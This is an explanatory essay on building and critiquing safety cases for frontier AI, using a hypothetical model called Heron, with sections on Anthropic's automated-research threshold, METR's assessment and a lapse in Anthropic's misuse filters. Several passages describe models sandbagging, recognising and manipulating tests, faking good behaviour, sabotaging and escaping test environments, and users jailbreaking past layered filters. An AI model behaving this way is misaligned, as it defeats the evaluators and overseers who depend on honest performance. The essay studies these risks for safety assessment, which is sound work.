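- **Assumptions:** Nobody steals the weights, the filters stay on, and the company does not retrain Heron substantially.
- **Confidence:** 95% in each of the five claims.
- **Reopen the case if:** a defeater turns up, an assumption fails, or the year ends.

The layout makes the weak points easy to find. The worst is in the top claim, because none of the listed evidence could support a figure like 1 in 10 million. A reviewer should send the case back for that reason alone. The developer would then have to find a way to estimate the probability or make a more modest claim.

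### Families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might use into four categories. They expect developers to move from one category to the next as models become more capable.

Inability arguments, like those for claims 3 and 4, share a standard set of premises. A red team lists the strategies by which people or the model could cause the harm, then designs safer proxy tasks that anyone using those strategies would have to be able to do. The model fails these tasks even after further training aimed at them (fine-tuning). The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability later, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people it stands in for. Inability arguments are practical today and can be very strong, but they don't scale to much more capable models. Clymer and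 colleagues expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that a model might be capable of harm but argues that restrictions around it will stop both the model and its users from causing harm. Claim 2 is a simple example.

In a trustworthiness argument, as in claim 5, the developer concedes that the model could do harm but argues that it will not. The model has to behave well in every situation that matters, including rare ones that testers never tried. It also must not be faking good behavior while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research.

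A developer can use deference when a system is too complex for people to assess. It first shows that an AI adviser is honest and at least as reliable as human experts, then relies on the adviser's judgement of the system. The first step requires a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, so the developer cannot use deference until it has made one.

Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and none gets full marks on all three.

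The AI Security Institute has tried to turn some of these ideas into documents that developers can use. Its researchers write sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and templates, which are rough arguments for a developer to fill in. The best-known template, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) singles it out for making capability tests central to the case, because a model's capabilities can't be worked out from its design. The institute's researchers have also helped write an example case for safeguards against misuse and a sketch for models trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

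### How confident the whole case can be

A confidence of 95% in each of Heron's claims sounds high. But the argument needs all five to be true. If they are independent, the probability of that is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, the developer has to add up the doubts. Five claims with a 5% doubt each give a total doubt of 25%, so the developer can be assured only of a 75% probability that all five are true. The probability is that low when no two claims are ever false together. It is highest, at 95%, when the claims are either all true or all false.

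The more premises an argument has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them are true. With twenty premises at 95% confidence each, the probability that all are true is 36% if they are independent, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is zero. To be 95% confident in Heron's five claims together, the developer would need about 99% confidence in each.

Bloomfield and Rushby used both calculations in earlier work, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend them for general use. Both give very low figures for any large case, and the figures depend little on how its parts fit together. Two claims can back each other up, as two independent filters do, and the combined doubt is then much smaller than either doubt alone. Heron's five claims do not work this way, because more evidence about biology will not help if the cyber claim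 is false.

The remaining doubt also affects the top claim. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10 million if the argument is right, but 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. With a 23% chance that it is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 4,400, more than 2,000 times the limit. To get near the limit, the developer would have to reduce its doubt about the whole argument to about 1 in 10,000. When a developer reports a tiny probability of catastrophe, the first question is how likely the reasoning behind it is to be wrong.

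Some engineers would rather leave numbers out of a safety case because they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the case for numbers with the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things. Their example against numbers is the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. They would check the logic first, then look for defeaters, and only then calculate. This order seems right for AI, where most of the inputs to the calculation would be opinions.

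### The Nimrod

In 2005 a team finished the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, judged in its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that the accident was avoidable. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

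*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, described how this happened. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturer. The crews and engineers who operated the Nimrod had no part in it, and very few knew the safety case existed. The ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. It did not deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

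He found similar problems in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". Consultants produced long documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but rarely asked whether the argument was any good, and the finished documents sat on shelves.

Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, because whoever writes one starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects reasons. Diagrams can make this worse. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) charts several yards long, and warned that people take false comfort in complexity.

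AI developers face the same temptations. A company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe may well start to think the next one is safe anyway, and its safety team may be writing the safety case after the launch date has been set.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", bringing them in-house, keeping them short and giving front-line staff a major role. The defence ministry's equipment organisation, DE&S, counts the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority among the review's most significant results. Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" for a different proposal, in which outside experts write the strongest case that a system is dangerous and a regulator weighs it against the developer's case, as in a trial. I expect this to counter confirmation bias better than a change of name would, provided the experts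 get proper pay and access.

### Whether AI developers borrowed the method or only the name

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice that makes it work. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing their record in aviation and nuclear power, but that record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

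Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI developers start their safety cases. Engineers in established industries begin a safety case with the design and maintain it until the system retires. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and the developer is deciding whether to deploy it, so the developer argues that the model is safe because testers could not find a problem. According to Feakins and colleagues, no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

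A fuller case for Heron's biology claim would start with the training data. The developer would record what dangerous material it removed before training, what risk remained, and how much refusal training and later safeguards reduced that risk. It would also track each hazard in a log, and a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues also find methodological errors. For example, one claim in the cyber template rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They question the focus on catastrophe as well, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

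In defence of a lighter approach, Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases depend on a precise specification, known ways of failing and components that people understand. But developers discover what a frontier model can do after training it, and its supplier may change it without telling the companies that build on it. Feakins and colleagues themselves concede that many quantitative methods may not transfer to frontier AI.

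A second answer is that there is little evidence that established practice works. Habli and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor and consisted mostly of literature reviews, interviews and detailed anecdotes. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique. Weak evidence makes it harder to insist on all of the traditional methods, though it doesn't show that they fail. Haddon-Cave's call for short, simple documents also lends some support to a lighter approach.

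Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would go further and have companies publish risk reports instead. Greenblatt worries that arguing for a fixed conclusion distorts people's thinking, and would prefer them to focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

These answers address the complaints about notation and paperwork fairly well, but they are much weaker on timing. If Wilkinson is right that most of the benefit comes from preparing the case, a developer that starts after training has missed the easiest chance to make changes. That developer also depends on tests of the finished model, and the 3/n rule limits what those tests can show. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing a rate of one failure in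 a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify aircraft because the way engineers develop them gives good reason, even before testing begins, to expect few or no critical faults.

AI developers do not yet have a comparable reason for confidence. A complete record of Heron's training would show what the company did, but nobody knows which training methods reliably produce a safe model. Starting the case earlier would help Heron's developer catch mistakes and remove hazards, but it would not by itself justify the confidence that aircraft engineers have before the first test flight.

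## Showing that the system lacks a dangerous capability

If Heron's developer can show that the model is too weak to do something dangerous, the developer does not have to show that the model is well behaved or that its filters work. This argument still holds if someone jailbreaks the model, so it is the most convenient one a developer can make.

Testers can observe only that Heron did not succeed under the conditions they tried. To show that it lacks the capability, they have to argue from those results that it could not succeed under any conditions that matter.

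### From a threat model to a pass mark

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template that applies this reasoning to cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways a model could contribute to a damaging attack, derives proxy tasks from each, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim that the cyber risk is acceptable. The following example, with invented details, applies the same steps to Heron.

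The threat model specifies an attacker, a target and a harm. For example, a criminal group of five competent programmers might want to shut down a national electricity grid for weeks. The developer breaks the attack into stages: getting into the operator's office network, moving from there to the control systems, finding an unknown flaw in them, and writing code that damages equipment. It then looks for a stage that neither the group nor Heron could manage. One such stage is enough to stop the attack, unless the group can get the missing ability elsewhere. If the group can buy a working exploit for the control systems, Heron's inability to find one does not prevent the attack.

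Testers can't attack a real power grid, so they build a proxy task, such as a simulated control system with a hidden flaw. The proxy has to be easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task.

The developer next sets the pass mark at which it will give up the inability argument. Suppose the hardest stage would take an expert 80 hours. Waiting until Heron can complete 80-hour tasks would be reckless, so the developer sets the mark at success on half of the tasks that take an expert 10 hours.

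The testers then have to try hard, and should aim to put in at least as much effort as attackers would. They give Heron good tools, many attempts and plenty of computing power. They use a version without refusal training, because a refusal doesn't show whether Heron can do the task, and they fine-tune that version on similar tasks.

The gap between 10 and 80 hours is the margin for later improvement. Suppose Heron falls just short of the pass mark, and better tools and prompting double the length of task it can handle every four months. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three doublings, so the argument holds for a year. If testing revealed only half of Heron's ability because elicitation was weak, Heron could already handle 20-hour tasks, and the argument holds for only eight months. The developer would not know which case applied.

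### How each step can fail

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once a model passes, its developer can no longer make that argument, but still doesn't know how dangerous the model is, because passing an easy test is poor evidence of danger. The developer can build harder tests, but these cost more and take longer to run, and the hardest ones start to resemble real attacks. OpenAI has already given Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity.

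Proxy tests can also mislead, because a model that fails a puzzle may still be able to carry out the attack the puzzle stands in for, by a method no human would choose. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to measure.

Construct validity is a main theme of the advice on safety evaluations that Anthropic published in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It wants evaluations to measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do. The company advises developers to define what they are measuring before they test, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

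Much of this advice concerns how a model treats its users, but it applies to inability tests too:

- Scores can shift with the order of the answer options, or with a change from multiple-choice to open questions. If Heron is close to the pass mark, such a choice could decide the result.
- An AI grader that wrongly rejects good answers makes a model look safer than it is.
- People tend to extract harmful information gradually, so a test with one question per conversation can underestimate the help a model gives.
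- A developer that defines the measure in advance has less room to move the pass mark after seeing the score.

Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, because some evaluations run with the usual safeguards off and models have got out of their intended test environments. This precaution is sensible, but it makes elicitation harder. An attacker would have internet access, so a model that fails without it has failed an artificially hard version of the task.

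A model may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Sandbagging weakens the case that the model lacks a capability more than poor elicitation by the testers does, because it does not go away when they add tools or attempts. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, since training that rewards success should bring out an ability the model was holding back. Fine-tuning works less well if the model never succeeds during training, because then there is nothing to reward.

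A model that recognises a test may still try as hard as it would elsewhere, in which case the result stands. But recognising tests would also let a model choose when to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so testers who find signs of recognition have to look for further evidence that the model really tried. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong argument against sabotage by its models, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

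### Acting as if the threshold is crossed

Many results will be unclear. Heron might pass some biology tasks, fail others and do surprisingly badly on a few. Under a precautionary rule, the developer treats a threshold as crossed once it can no longer rule out that the system has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them.

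The case for the rule rests mostly on costs. Suppose the extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm if Heron is dangerous. They are then worth installing if the chance that Heron is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. No current test can estimate that chance so precisely, so the developer might as well install the safeguards rather than keep arguing about the score.

The rule gives developers less reason to find out how capable a model is, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the company has found a danger or merely failed to rule one out. The rule also assumes that suitable safeguards exist. Developers have filters they can switch on for biology, but much of what they would need for automated AI research is still among their planned projects.

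### One threshold in full: automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research.

One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The other is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". It has three parts:

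- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
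- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in two. Doubling the rate would therefore mean an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments.

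Anthropic at first used fairly direct tests, in which models attempted research tasks, but these have begun to saturate. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still denied that AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

The remaining evidence was indirect, and most of it was hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

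Staff surveys give higher figures and deserve less weight. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent on it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey.

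### What METR measured

METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

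The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It could include three models that Anthropic had finished training since July and not released. The estimate depends a good deal on what goes into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
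|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

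METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that these are tasks a computer can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

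METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Still, a new technique can speed up progress without automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

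The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster.

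The safety reason for removing passages is serious, because publishing a method for acceleration could increase the risk of it. But the removals also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell which passages the company removed for which reason. The estimate of 1.9 comes with enough detail for an outsider to dispute it, while the 80% figure rests almost entirely on expert judgment.

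### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Nobody can say with confidence from these figures that progress has doubled, because the confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it. AI's 80% share of the acceleration does not resolve the uncertainty either. An acceleration of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so on simple addition AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, but the policy does not require AI to account for the whole doubling.

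On the third part of the definition, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The experts disagree, partly because they are judging different dates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", without showing how close to 2 it was. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still lean towards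 thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the later assessment and concluded that it had.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold in about two weeks. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

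One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Relying on expectation is also reasonable, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling will act late. But outsiders now have to trust a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it also redacted forecasts from METR's report.

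Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by logging all critical AI development, having AI search the logs for threats, and pursuing ambitious security projects, among other steps. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications". At the end of the month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a further measure in an essay that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

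### What is left of the argument

Developers can still argue that AI is unable to fully replace their researchers. Anthropic writes in its card for Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot build its own successor unaided but may be able to in the near future. These statements suggest that the remaining gap is small.

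The argument also remains good for smaller models, and for any threat where a model fails an easy test by a wide margin after serious elicitation. For the leading models, there are fewer and fewer such threats. Tests of single models also cannot rule out acceleration. A company can double its pace of research with a set of models even if none of them could do the research alone. A developer could therefore truthfully report that every model had failed the replacement test even though it had already crossed the acceleration threshold.

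Faster progress also makes all the company's other inability arguments expire sooner. Heron's three doublings lasted a year at one every four months. If the doublings come twice as fast, they last six months, the longest interval Anthropic's policy allows between risk reports.

Developers can usually make only narrower claims about their best models. In its policy, Anthropic expects early safety arguments about sabotage by a company's own AI to rely heavily on the limits of what the models can do, and later ones to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the models' behaviour. The evidence it lists includes a test showing that a model could not carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. This is still an inability claim, but its truth depends on how closely people are watching as well as on how capable the model is.

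## Showing that safeguards prevent misuse

Heron crossed the threshold for biology, so its developer needs to argue that the safeguards make people very unlikely to get Heron's help with a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case. Such a case is harder to keep true than an inability argument, which holds for every user because the model lacks the skill. Safeguards have to withstand people who look for weaknesses in them, and somebody has to make sure they are switched on.

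### The layers

No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers use several. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an assistant that a company runs on its own servers. Anthropic's policy adds trusted access and protection of the model's weights.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it should stop |
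|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | People who simply ask |
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers check each request and each answer | Harmful answers that the model would have given |
| Account checks | Users prove who they are | Banned users who come back under another name |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get exemptions from some filters | Needless blocking of legitimate work |
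| Detection and bans | The company reviews suspicious activity, closes accounts and reports the worst cases to the police | Repeated attempts by the same person |
| Rapid repair | The company collects jailbreaks and retrains the model and filters on them | The spread of a jailbreak from one person to many |
| Weight security | The company limits who can reach the model's files | Theft of a copy that runs without the other safeguards |

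As part of rapid repair, the hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its models every 24 hours. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a lone amateur could afford them.

Developers need records to detect misuse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because each request in a weapons project can look harmless on its own. The company has caught several attacks through hijacked customer accounts only by comparing many requests. Customers who had asked it to keep no data will lose some privacy.

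Anthropic protects its model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies with controls that include two-person approval for access and caps on how much data can leave its systems. These controls do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. So if a safety case assumes that nobody steals the weights, as Heron's does, its developer cannot guarantee that assumption. Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic calls its defences against this "not yet highly robust".

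The need for safeguards can also delay a launch. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release until it had stronger filters, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### What a second layer adds

Imagine that Heron has two layers and each stops 90% of attempts. The share of attempts that gets past both is

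share that gets past layer 1 × share of those that also gets past layer 2

If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attempts get past both. If every attempt that beats one layer also beats the other, the figure is 0.1 × 1, or 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a company may well train both filters on similar examples. The separate 90% scores aren't enough to calculate it, but the developer can find it by testing layer 2 on the attempts that got past layer 1.

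The difference directly affects the expected harm. The figures below are invented. They are based on 200 people a year trying to get help with a weapon, Heron's help raising a person's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 1,000, and an attack killing 10,000 people.

| | Layers fail independently | Layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Bypass rate | 1% | 10% |
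| People who get help | 2 | 20 |
| Extra attacks expected per year | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Extra deaths expected per year | 20 | 200 |

Heron's safety case set a limit of 1 in 10 million per year, and even the figure in the better column, 0.002, is 20,000 times that. If the other figures stayed the same, the bypass rate would have to be about 1 in 2 million to meet the limit. The developer could also try to show that fewer people make the attempt, or that Heron helps them less, but the developer has little control over either.

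The table counts each person once, but people can try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after five tries would cut that to about 5%. So the percentage of blocked prompts is a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how many tries an attacker gets and how much time, effort or money each one takes.

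### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Their safety case concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a threshold.

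The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of the steps to making the weapon. Red-teamers, who are paid to get past the safeguards, try to get the model to answer these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how the number of requests answered grows with the hours spent.

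Bans would keep interrupting the red-teaming, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours that anyone worked.

The next step is what the paper calls an uplift model. It needs two more relationships: how the chance of success grows with the time a novice puts in, and how much time novices are willing to put in. In a much simplified version with invented figures, 100 novices start trying to make a weapon each year, and each of those who see the project through has a 1% chance of success.

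| Situation | Time the project takes | Novices who persist | Attacks expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3 years | 2 | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 year | 20 | 0.20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2.5 years | 4 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the red team's results imply that the safeguards add a year and a half of work. The assistant adds 0.02 attacks a year with the safeguards and would add 0.18 without them. The developer multiplies 0.02 by the harm from one attack and compares the result with T.

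This method updates the risk estimate after release, so it can give the developer a warning that a pass-or-fail test before launch can't. The red team keeps working and follows new jailbreaks as users would. If it starts to succeed faster, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes the threshold T.

The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them look weak. The number of novices who persist is probably the weakest. If 10 novices rather than 4 would work for two and a half years, the added risk is four times as high. Nobody has counted such people, so the model relies on surveys of experts.

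The red-teamers must also be more competent than novices on average, with similar resources and good reason to try hard. A developer can pay for much of this, but may have to rely on expert judgement for tactics that would be illegal to test. The requests must be representative, and the model must behave the same way in the tests as it does in use. The case must also show that the assistant could cause this class of harm only by helping novices along this one route. Misuse by experts and well-funded groups needs a separate case.

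The risk also depends on how quickly the developer repairs failed safeguards. The example allows a month to notice and fix a problem, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. They require the developer to bound the risk if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that time. In the table, a month without safeguards would add 0.015 attacks, three quarters of what a year with safeguards adds. One publicly shared jailbreak could therefore account for much of the year's risk.

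The last assumption is that the company keeps the safeguards in place throughout. The paper's outline lists no supporting claims for this assumption, perhaps because it seemed the easiest part of the case.

### Anthropic's case in August 2026

Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The first covers help for people with basic technical training, and the second covers help that could let a well-funded team develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

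For non-novel weapons, the argument relies on safeguards. The table of contents of Anthropic's February risk report lists real-time filters, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme. In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep the filters at least as robust as the first version it deployed. The company expects to meet its "strong argument" standard continuously, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

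For novel weapons, Anthropic still relies partly on what its models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was the first to use a new threshold for this threat, which covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The previous threshold covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty.

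thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. The worry seems justified. Significant help to a capable team is close to what the old wording described, so the conclusion that the models fall below the threshold owes something to the redrafting.

Some of the supporting arguments are indirect. Anthropic considered whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent that is exempt from the filters and use it for weapons work. It judged that this was extremely unlikely to provide meaningful help, partly because criminals would already be hijacking such agents on a large scale for free computing if they could, and nobody seems to have managed it. This is decent evidence against an easy and reliable method, but weaker evidence against a single success, which might be all that a weapons project needs.

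### Eleven months without filters

The same report disclosed that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

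The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Filters and monitoring are nominally two layers, but one setting disabled both, which is the most extreme form of the "fail together" column in the calculation.

The remaining identity checks were weak. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

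Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains what first alerted Anthropic to the gap. Anthropic had no record of the flags, so it had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the contractors' transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

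Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and getting serious help with a weapon would take weeks of them. That is plausible, but the review has a weakness. A job attacking the model would have been the best cover for someone who wanted dangerous answers, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from people in that job. Even if all 30 were harmless, a simple sampling calculation allows for up to about 35 harmful ones among the 378, at 95% confidence. Reading the rest might not settle the matter, because requests from a contractor paid to ask for dangerous information look much like requests from someone who wants it.

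In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low". It now says that assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised the February rating to "low". It also now considers it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

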